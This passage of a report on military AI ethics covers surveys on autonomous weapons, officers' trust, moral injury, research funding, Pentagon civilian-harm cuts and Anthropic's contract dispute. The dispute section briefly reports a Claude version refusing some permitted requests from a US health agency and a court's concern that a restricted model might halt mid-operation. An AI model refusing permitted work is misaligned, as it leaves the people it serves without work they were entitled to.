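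## What can surveys and soldiers' experience tell us about dignity?

Surveys can show how widely people share the revulsion that critics of autonomous weapons appeal to, and what weakens it, but not whether killing by machine violates anyone's dignity. In the most informative experiment, nearly everyone wanted a human to choose the target when human and machine were equally accurate, but most switched to the machine if it mistook fewer civilians for fighters. There is much less evidence about the people who carry out strikes, and very little about the people who live where they happen.

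### Why opinion is thought to matter

Campaigners cite polls partly because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. When no specific rule applies, people remain protected under the clause by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch relied on it in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report against autonomous weapons.

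Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty rule applies. On a broad reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but did not use it to declare those weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

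A more basic objection is that majority support does not make a moral claim true. Majorities have approved of racial segregation, for example. If people have dignity whatever others think of them, a poll cannot prove whether autonomous weapons violate it.

Sparrow argues from convention that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful partly because people see it that way, so opinion matters more directly to his argument. Other critics can treat shared revulsion as weak evidence of a real wrong, but only if it lasts after people understand the case. If the revulsion disappears when people hear that the machine is accurate, they were probably worried about accuracy.

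### What people object to

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In an Ipsos survey of 26 countries in December 2018, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the survey. Gallup later asked Americans about developing "AI-enabled weapons", a broader category, and found 48% against and 39% in favour. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that answers shifted when respondents were asked to assume that another country was already developing them. In ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), a poll for an American advocacy group, 66% wanted safeguards, but the question combined fully autonomous weapons with domestic mass surveillance, so the result doesn't show which of the two worried people.

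*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separates the question of whether a system kills from the question of how much it does by itself, which most polls combine. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average ratings from Germany and the UK show the pattern.

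| What the AI does | Non-lethal use | Germany | UK | Lethal use | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | Finds supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.08 | Identifies targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| Recommends during combat | Suggests evacuation routes | 5.10 | 4.94 | Suggests attack options | 4.80 | 4.45 |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that jam communications | 4.91 | 4.71 | Destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 3.89 |

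Making the first use lethal lowers its rating by 0.41 points in both countries. Making the non-lethal use fully automatic lowers it by about the same amount, 0.42 in Germany and 0.37 in the UK. If the two effects added up, the system that kills by itself would score 4.50 in Germany and 4.30 in the UK. The real scores are 0.35 and 0.41 points lower, so people object to the combination more than the two separate effects would predict. This extra drop is modest compared with the spread of individual answers to that question, which typically varied by about 1.9 points around the average. The six uses also differ in other ways, such as an evacuation route saving lives, which may have raised its score.

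The lethal autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the UK. Software that identifies targets for air strikes, the use closest to the Minab case, scored well above the midpoint in both countries in the table. Fieldwork ended on 2 March, two days after the Minab strike, so hardly any answers could reflect it.

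The same people agreed strongly with the critics' principle that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, which Germans rated 6.17 out of 7 on average. Germans also gave 5.65 to the statement that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, yet they rated a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.15. The wording probably explains some of this, since the survey called the machine a "defence system", and many people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. But quoting only the first answer would exaggerate how firmly people hold the principle.

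Jungherr and colleagues also found that overall support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief in AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had no detectable link with overall support. It was associated with lower ratings for the lethal autonomous system, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the one with AI's perceived benefits. These correlations don't show why people hold their views.

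### Does the objection survive a more accurate machine?

In an early survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% opposed autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of the question and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. Support rose when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say these weapons violated the public conscience.

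In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had suggested military advantages to survey respondents but no drawbacks, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. More importantly, Carpenter argued that conscience holds people back from doing what is useful, so showing that they give way to military advantage does not measure it. Some people will accept torture when told that a bomb is about to go off, but they may still object to it morally.

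Horowitz's reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), denied that the study had measured conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may be a passing reaction that politicians could easily change. Answers to a plain question also can't show whether people dislike autonomy or weapons in general.

Carpenter is more convincing about military advantage. But sparing civilians is also a moral reason, and Horowitz's experiment did not test it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested it in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Respondents had to choose between a drone whose pilot selects the target and one whose software does, so a general dislike of weapons could not determine their answers.

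With no information about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers told other groups how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. Their published odds ratios imply roughly these shares for the autonomous drone:

- 13% when both drones made equally many mistakes;
- 61% when the piloted drone made slightly more;
- 66% when the piloted drone made many more.

The objection mostly disappears when a human pilot would endanger more civilians, though about a third of respondents still wanted the pilot. Some of them may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. Even those who thought the risks were equal leaned towards the pilot. Most people seem to treat human choice as a tie-breaker, which is the modest version of the dignity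 argument, while a minority seem to treat it as closer to an absolute requirement.

The preference may have little to do with dignity as people understand the word. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Respondents who scored higher on a dignity scale were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but one of the scale's three questions was whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, which is close to asking about the drone itself. Most respondents also thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for the autonomous drone's mistakes, but telling them that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use it.

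The same team and a German colleague, Anja Dahlmann, later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary from PRCP, the team's research centre in Prague, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Some discomfort may remain however good machines become. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports nine studies, covering medicine, law, driving and the military, and concludes that the aversion is hard to eliminate.

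### What serving officers say

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that opposition to these weapons was highest among active-duty troops. Later evidence about officers comes mainly from Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the US draws its generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems that varied in purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and five other features.

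On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Raising civilian deaths from at most two to the highest number in the experiment lowered trust by 0.31, over three times the effect of full autonomy. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

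Lushenko (2024) points out in *Trust but verify* that fewer than 100 officers took part and that they were not a representative sample. In a follow-up study, nearly 500 officer cadets trusted the systems more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that helped the mission.

Lushenko thinks the officers' concern for civilians contradicts Renic and Schwarz's claim that remote weapons erode moral restraint. But that concern is weak evidence against their claim, because Renic and Schwarz describe what years of routine killing do to the people who run such systems, whereas the survey recorded what officers say they value. The survey also defined trust as the expectation that a system will perform reliably, so an officer could trust a weapon and still think it wrong to use. None of the survey's nine features concerned dignity.

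A related claim is that drones and AI win public support by making targets seem less than human. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) says nobody had tested this claim and describes a new experiment with Americans and Israelis, without giving results. In two earlier studies by Lushenko and co-authors, support for drone strikes was highest when respondents learned nothing about the target's appearance, sex or location. This fits the worry about treating people as data when killing them, though the drones in those studies had human operators.

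### Moral injury and moral skill

Drone crews are the closest existing comparison for officers who use targeting software, since they also kill from a distance through a screen. But a drone crew may watch someone for days before a strike and see the bodies afterwards, while an officer with three minutes for each target may not see the person before the strike or the bodies after it.

Drone crews do not appear to be diagnosed with mental illness more often than other aircrew. In 2013, the US military researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates after adjusting for age, deployments and other differences. The next year, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators, a lower rate than studies usually find in troops returning from combat.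 Both studies may have undercounted cases, because a diagnosis can end a flying career.

They also measure post-traumatic stress, when moral injury is more relevant here. Psychologists usually trace post-traumatic stress to danger or horror, and moral injury to guilt, shame or betrayal. A pilot can sleep well and still believe he did something unforgivable. Evidence of moral injury in drone crews comes largely from interviews and memoirs, often by people who left the service and chose to speak out. These accounts show that moral injury occurs, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

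AI advice could make moral injury less likely if officers feel that the software shares the responsibility. It could also make the injury worse. An officer who learns that she approved a strike on a school in 20 seconds, on advice she never checked, may find that harder to live with than a mistake she made through her own reasoning. She may also feel betrayed by the superiors who told her to rely on the system.

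Researchers have partly tested the first idea. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators weighing an attack against the risk to bystanders. In some rounds, an aggressive or a cautious AI advised them. The advice influenced their decisions in the hard cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved. But this was a simulation, and feeling less responsible during an exercise may not protect someone who later sees photographs of real victims. No published study appears to have followed officers who use targeting software to see whether they feel more or less guilt.

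The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a different concern, which she calls moral deskilling. She argues that soldiers learn restraint, courage and good judgement by practising them in real situations, much as doctors learn to diagnose. If software makes the routine decisions, officers lose the practice they need for the exceptional ones. Vallor accepts that technology could also improve moral skill, for instance by giving people more time to think.

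Nobody seems to have tested this in an armed force, but a medical study offers a partial parallel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish specialists who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the specialists worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they started using it to 22.4% afterwards. This makes Vallor's hypothesis more plausible, but the study was a before-and-after comparison of a visual skill, so it doesn't show that moral judgement fades in the same way. An army could test the hypothesis by giving officers difficult cases to judge without software when they join a targeting unit and again a year later, then comparing their results with those of a similar unit that does not use AI.

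### Asking the people under the drones

Opinion research on autonomous weapons mostly covers people who are unlikely to face one. The nine-country survey left out active conflict zones, including Ukraine. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) went beyond the usual Western countries by surveying people in India and Japan as well as France and the United States, but it did not cover places under regular air attack. All participants in the experiment set in a Nigerian village were American.

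The best-known interviews with people living under drones come from Pakistan. For *Living Under Drones* (2012), researchers from the Stanford and New York University law schools spoke to 69 people from North Waziristan who had witnessed strikes, survived them or lost relatives in them. Many described constant fear as the drones circled overhead. Some avoided funerals and meetings or kept their children home from school. The charity Reprieve, which campaigned against the strikes, had asked for the study, and a Pakistani legal group that represented victims helped find interviewees.

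The political scientist Aqil Shah reached a very different result in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018). Shah interviewed well over 100 adults from the same district, and most supported the strikes, often because they feared the militants more. Both samples were selective, and people had good reason to hate the drones if they had lost relatives in the strikes, or to welcome them if they had suffered under the militants.

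Neither study asked about autonomous weapons, because people operated those drones. But the US sometimes attacked unidentified men whose behaviour matched a pattern, which is close to what critics fear software would do. Researchers could have asked residents whether being judged by a pattern felt worse than being singled out by name, or whether they mainly wanted the attacks to stop.

Researchers studying this question would have to set up protections for the people involved before collecting any data. Armed groups may treat an interviewer as a spy, and a military could use the notes as intelligence. The researchers should therefore take no money from a party to the conflict, record no names or locations, and work with displaced people in places that no armed group controls. Local researchers and survivors should help write the questions and be able to stop the project. The researchers should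 also give participants access to counselling and tell them clearly that taking part will not lead to compensation or an inquiry.

The researchers could begin with about 60 long interviews, recruiting through schools, clinics and markets as well as victims' groups. They would first ask what, if anything, made an attack wrong apart from the deaths, without mentioning machines or dignity. A later survey of about 600 people could compare attacks in a fictional country, so that nobody had to imagine a relative's death. Each attack would kill the same people, but a pilot, an officer approving a recommendation or a machine would choose them. The researchers could then ask respondents whether they would still want a person to choose if that meant more civilian deaths, and how many more. They could also ask whether an explanation or an apology from a named person would matter to them.

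With 600 respondents, the margin of error for a simple percentage is about 4 points, or nearly 6 if people from the same community tend to give similar answers. Displaced people may also think differently from those who stayed, and Sparrow's worry about coerced consent applies to their answers too. If most respondents saw no difference between the pilot and the machine, campaigners could no longer assume that they speak for the victims on this point. If most wanted a person to choose even when that meant some additional deaths, the result would contradict sceptics' claim that people under fire care only about surviving.

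## Who funds and does this research now?

Governments pay for most research on the ethics of military AI, either directly or through research councils. University researchers can usually publish what they find, but they rarely see records of real strikes. Researchers inside a military have better access, but their superiors decide what they may publish and whether their work continues. In 2025, the year before the US went to war with Iran, the Pentagon cut about 90% of the staff in its programme for studying and preventing civilian harm.

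### The main funders and institutes

Most university projects depend on grants that last a few years. Ingvild Bode, who argues that control comes from decisions made throughout a system's life, has led several such projects at the University of Southern Denmark. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British private foundation, funded her work on autonomous weapons and international norms from 2018 to 2021. The European Research Council, which awards EU money for basic research, funded her larger project, AutoNorms, from August 2020 to July 2025.

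AutoNorms examined how AI in targeting changes international norms on the use of force, according to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, an entry in the EU research database CORDIS. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, explains that Bode studies everyday practices as well as treaties and speeches. For instance, if air-defence crews routinely confirm whatever their system recommends, states may come to accept this as human control without anyone deciding that it is enough. A second grant from the council, listed in CORDIS as *Governing AI Technologies in Weapon Systems from the Bottom Up*, supports work on practices that could strengthen human control.

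| Body or project | Funder and years | What it studies | Access to soldiers or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNorms, Denmark | European Research Council, 2020–2025 | How AI weapons change norms on the use of force | Mainly public sources and interviews |
| DILEMA, Asser Institute, The Hague | Dutch Research Council, since 2020 | How to build law and ethics into military AI | Contacts in Dutch defence research |
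| ELSA Lab Defence, Netherlands | Dutch Research Council, since 2022 | How armed forces can use AI lawfully and with public acceptance | Partners include TNO and the Netherlands Defence Academy |
| ASIMOV and In the Moment, US | DARPA, since 2024 and 2022 | How to measure ethical difficulty; when people will trust an algorithm with battlefield triage | Simulated missions and medical cases |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Geneva | Mostly voluntary contributions from states | Options for governing military AI | Regular contact with officials |
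| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | Swedish government and project grants | Legal limits on autonomous weapons; bias in military AI | Mainly interviews and workshops |
| Red Cross (ICRC), Geneva | Mostly governments | What humanitarian law requires of new weapons | Confidential talks with armed forces |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague | Dutch government, since 2023 | Principles for responsible military use | Members with military and diplomatic experience |
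| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Mainly private foundations, since 2019 | US policy on AI, including automation bias | Mainly public records and interviews |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, US | Pentagon, since 2023; $7 million a year before the cuts | How US operations harm civilians and how to prevent it | Military staff and data, but not the Minab investigation |

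The Red Cross may learn more from armed forces than any university does, but it promises them confidentiality, so other researchers can't check or use most of what it hears.

The field's total funding is hard to calculate because UNIDIR, SIPRI and the Red Cross pay for this work out of larger budgets. Spending on the technology is easier to find. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. These contracts are only a small part of what the Pentagon spends on AI, but Anthropic's two-year agreement alone would have averaged $100 million a year at its maximum value. By comparison, officials put the cost of all the Pentagon's civilian-protection work at about $80 million before the cuts.

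### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in August 2022, after many civilians died in US operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 tasks, which the department meant to finish by the end of September 2025. Specialists at the regional commands studied civilian life around possible targets and sometimes argued against a strike. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected data.

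Some of the tasks addressed errors that psychologists find in experiments. The Army reopened a school for "red teams", whose job is to challenge a plan and catch mistaken identifications. Special operations commanders added training on cognitive bias to mission rehearsals. The Joint Staff, which supports the US military's most senior officers, had to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. An officer who reads that a building is "probably" a headquarters needs to know whether the analyst meant 55% or 90%. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, doubted that the Joint Staff's work on this met the plan's intent.

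By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The inspector general also found problems that predated the cuts. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for each task.

Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled the military's top commanders about reducing the civilian-protection programme. ProPublica obtained a memo about the poll, and Defense One also published ProPublica's investigation, as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The options were to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The commanders responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three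 options and asked to keep the whole programme.

Megan Rose, one of the reporters, said in WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) that all the commanders had rejected cuts. That is slightly too strong, since nine of them chose a large cut, though the poll offered no smaller one. Central Command separately pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists, more than the ten in Bloomberg's account. It warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It also said it needed at least nine people to do the work, but it had one when the war with Iran began.

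Across the department, the programme shrank by roughly 88%, from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Just Security reports that several commands lost their whole teams. The centre went from 40 people to nine, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced any decision about the programme. According to the inspector general, it broke down anyway as people left, the steering committee stopped meeting and the Army stopped paying for training and software. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and follow a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying and recommended a plan to fix this, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed one.

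The worst loss for researchers may be the records database, which would have given every command a standard way to report and store incidents of civilian harm. The Army had completed three of five test versions, and the system was due to start on 1 October 2025, but the Army ended the funding. The database would have been an obvious place to record which strikes used AI, though someone would have had to add that information.

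Turse reports, citing an unreleased Pentagon document, that the centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could help the centre's nine staff sort through reports from several wars, but if it relies on the same outdated records as the targeting staff, it could repeat their mistakes. The centre does not appear to have published any test of the assistant's accuracy. Officials also told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

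Critics connect the cuts with later deaths. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded in its spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen, with most of the deaths in two strikes. But nobody has shown that a full staff would have stopped those strikes or the one on Minab. The commanders' advice is better evidence that the programme was useful. They had fought wars with its help, and some of its staff were there to question their plans. Commanders tend to defend their own staff, but these commanders were also disagreeing with a new superior who had made his views clear.

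In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. The mildest option in the 2025 poll would have left the same share. Under Colby's proposal, all regional commands could restore their teams, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. He wrote that this would be enough for investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed. In August ProPublica still described the revival as a possibility, and no announcement appears to have followed.

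The Pentagon has cut other research too. In March 2025 it cancelled 91 social science studies and ended the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid university researchers since 2008 to study the social causes of conflict. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons from 94 government staff to 46. The Pentagon's AI office once had a responsible AI team that published a toolkit for developers, but it is unclear how many people still do that work. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism", and to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

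### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

That clause led to a legal dispute over whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

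Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI signed a contract that allowed all lawful uses, while keeping its own safety guardrails.

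Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and the ban on contractors, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation.

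On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The remaining designation stays in force in the meantime. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by that month.

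The government's supporters argue that elected leaders should decide how to fight a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it may not sell to the military while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On the other side, 17 former US officials from both parties warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to a later report by Vincent.

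Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" implies. Its limits existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see directly how the military used Claude. A safeguard in the government version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but it could not block the requests, and Anthropic could not read the scores. It is more plausible that a model might refuse a task, because developers also train their models to decline some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

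Anthropic's limits were also narrow. They ruled out lethal autonomous warfare but allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so they probably would not have stopped an officer from using Claude to help choose a target that she then approved. A supplier that wanted to prevent another Minab would need different terms, such as a duty to recheck old records or report failures, and a way to find out whether the military had complied. A military can also change suppliers as long as a competitor will accept fewer limits.

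### How funders can influence results

A defence ministry usually wants to know how to use AI well, so it pays for research on training, testing and design. It is less interested in whether to use AI at all. Ministries also control access to soldiers, and a researcher who embarrasses a ministry may not get volunteers for another study. But psychologists working without the military's help have mostly had to study students and online volunteers instead of soldiers.

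Companies know the most about their own products, but have reasons to publish their successes and to blame failures on data or users. A company's warning about its own product is more believable when the company loses money by giving it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, which makes its doubts about autonomous weapons more credible. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, and outsiders would need to see its test results to judge whether the doubts are justified. UNIDIR runs a forum on AI, security and ethics that it set up with Microsoft, which sells software to armed forces. Such a forum gives researchers useful technical knowledge, but also gives a supplier a say in which problems they discuss.

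Campaigns have the opposite interest. They look for evidence that supports a ban, and they can choose survey questions and cases with that in mind. Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, helped publish a report on air-defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts, according to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*. The group's involvement does not make the findings wrong, and Bode has also won European grants through competitive peer review. As with a ministry's study, readers can ask whether the funder would have published the opposite result.

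Governments that support this research can also narrow its scope, though less visibly. Dutch public money supports DILEMA, the ELSA lab and the commission in The Hague. The Dutch government has promoted the "responsible" use of military AI since it hosted the first international summit on the subject in 2023, and all three work on versions of that idea. The research council awards its grants independently, so the overlap need not reflect political pressure. But a researcher who thinks responsible use is impossible, or that the phrase mainly reassures the public, may find fewer calls for proposals that fit.

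Funders' interests probably affect which questions researchers ask more than what they find. CNA works for the US military, yet its findings on how often troops mistook civilians for fighters reflected poorly on the military.

### What goes unfunded

None of the bodies in the table appears to be using military records to compare AI-assisted strikes with other strikes. The Pentagon's centre was best placed to do so before it lost most of its staff. Nor does anyone appear to be tracking over several years whether officers who use targeting software suffer moral injury or lose skill. Such a study would have to run longer than most grants, and the software would probably go through several versions in that time.

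Research money and access are concentrated in the United States and Europe. Outsiders know much less about how officers in Russia, China or Israel check the advice of AI systems, although those countries' armed forces also use or develop them. People who live near the targets get even less attention. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's retreat has left victims without access to repair and amends. The retreat has also removed some of the few officials whose job was to hear from victims.

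Some of these gaps would cost little to fill. Researchers could repeat the aircraft-identification experiment with serving officers for far less than the price of one cruise missile, if a commander let the officers take part. A private foundation could pay for interviews with displaced survivors now, because they need no access to military files. Funding alone would not be enough to compare strikes, which would require security clearances and access to files that the military now keeps secret.

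## What studies and institutions would answer the open questions?

Armed forces could help answer some of the open questions within a year or two by lending researchers a few hundred officers. Answering others requires access to secret strike files. No institution now working on military AI seems to have both that access and the independence to publish its findings.

| Open question | Study | Access needed | Who could run it |
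|---|---|---|---|
| Do officers catch wrong recommendations? | Experiment with planted errors | Serving officers and a simulator, but no secret data | A university with a military staff college |
| Do AI-assisted strikes harm fewer civilians? | Comparison of similar strikes with and without AI | Strike files and outside reports of harm | Outside researchers with security clearance |
| How often does a strike go wrong although everyone took care? | Case-by-case review of failed strikes | Logs, software and interviews with staff | An independent investigation board |
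| Does targeting software lead to moral injury or loss of skill? | Repeated tests of the same officers over about five years | Officers' time and confidential health data | A university that keeps the data away from commanders |
| Do armies review targeting software before using it? | Audit of weapons reviews | Review files, with secret details removed | A parliamentary auditor |
| Do people near the strikes care who or what chose the target? | Interviews, then a survey | None from the military | Local researchers with a university |
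| How much must a person understand for a decision to be their own? | Philosophical argument, informed by experiments | None | Universities |

The comparison of strikes matters most to civilians and is the hardest to do well. An army introducing new software could make the comparison much stronger by drawing lots to decide which headquarters get the software first. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial and use it when hospitals can't all adopt a treatment at once. Because chance sets the order, harder targets or looser rules are less likely to explain any difference between strikes with and without the software. But an army has few headquarters, so one unusual commander could still distort the result.

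### An experiment with serving officers

The easiest study to start would test whether showing officers more information helps them reject wrong advice from software. Researchers would randomly assign officers to two groups. One group would see the software's recommendation and confidence score for a building. The other would also see a recent photograph of the building and the date when someone last confirmed what it was used for.

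Suppose officers with the ordinary screen follow 9% of wrong recommendations, close to the 8.3% estimated for the West Point cadets. The researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 5%. The number of trials they need in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.09 and p₂ is 0.05. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which sets the significance level at 5%. If the screens made no difference, chance would produce a significant result about one time in 20. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a true fall from 9% to 5% four times in five. This gives

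n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0819 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 634

Each group therefore needs about 630 independent trials in which the advice is wrong. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 9% to 7%, would take nearly 2,900 such trials per group.

The trials are independent only if each comes from a different officer, and few armies would lend more than 1,200 officers for one trial each. Researchers would instead give each officer several wrong recommendations. But an officer who is careless in one trial tends to be careless in others, so her tenth trial adds less information than a new officer's first. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per officer and ρ is the correlation between one officer's results. The numbers below assume a correlation of 0.1.

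| Wrong recommendations per officer | Trials per group | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 634 | 634 |
| 5 | 888 | 178 |
| 10 | 1,205 | 121 |
| 20 | 1,839 | 92 |
| 50 | 3,741 | 75 |

Giving each officer more trials reduces the number of officers needed, but never below about 63 per group at this correlation. If the correlation were 0.3, a study that showed each officer ten wrong recommendations would need 235 officers per group instead of 121.

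Giving each officer ten wrong recommendations is a reasonable compromise and would require 242 officers in all. The researchers could mix these with 90 correct recommendations, which would be more realistic than the earlier experiments, where about half the advice was wrong. At a minute each, the 100 decisions would fit into two sessions of under an hour each.

Researchers also need the 90 correct recommendations to check that the new screen does not just make officers refuse more recommendations of every kind, including correct ones. Assuming the same correlation, the experiment could detect a rise from 10% to about 14% in the share of correct recommendations they refuse.

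The 9% is a guess, and people may follow wrong advice more often when errors are rare. If the true figure were 20%, detecting a four-point fall would take about 1,440 independent trials per group. A pilot with about 30 officers would provide a rough estimate of the rate before the army commits more people.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, and the ministry should agree in writing that it may remove secrets from the results but not block their publication. Officers' superiors should never see individual scores, or participants will answer in whatever way seems safest for their careers. Even a clear success would show only that the screen helps in a simulator, so the army would still have to test it with planted errors in realistic exercises.

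### Proposals from The Hague and the UN

Most proposals for new institutions are about sharing knowledge rather than producing it. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the commission that the Dutch government set up, makes five core recommendations:

- base military AI on ethical principles and international law;
- agree, in legally binding form, that humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons;
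- adopt national policies that keep people responsible from design to retirement, with proper training and testing;
- set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society;
- create an international network of experts.

The network would keep a repository of AI incidents and help militaries assess their own readiness. The commission also wants a binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. But unlike a near-collision, which both navies could see, software mislabelling a school would happen inside one military's headquarters, out of a foreign government's sight.

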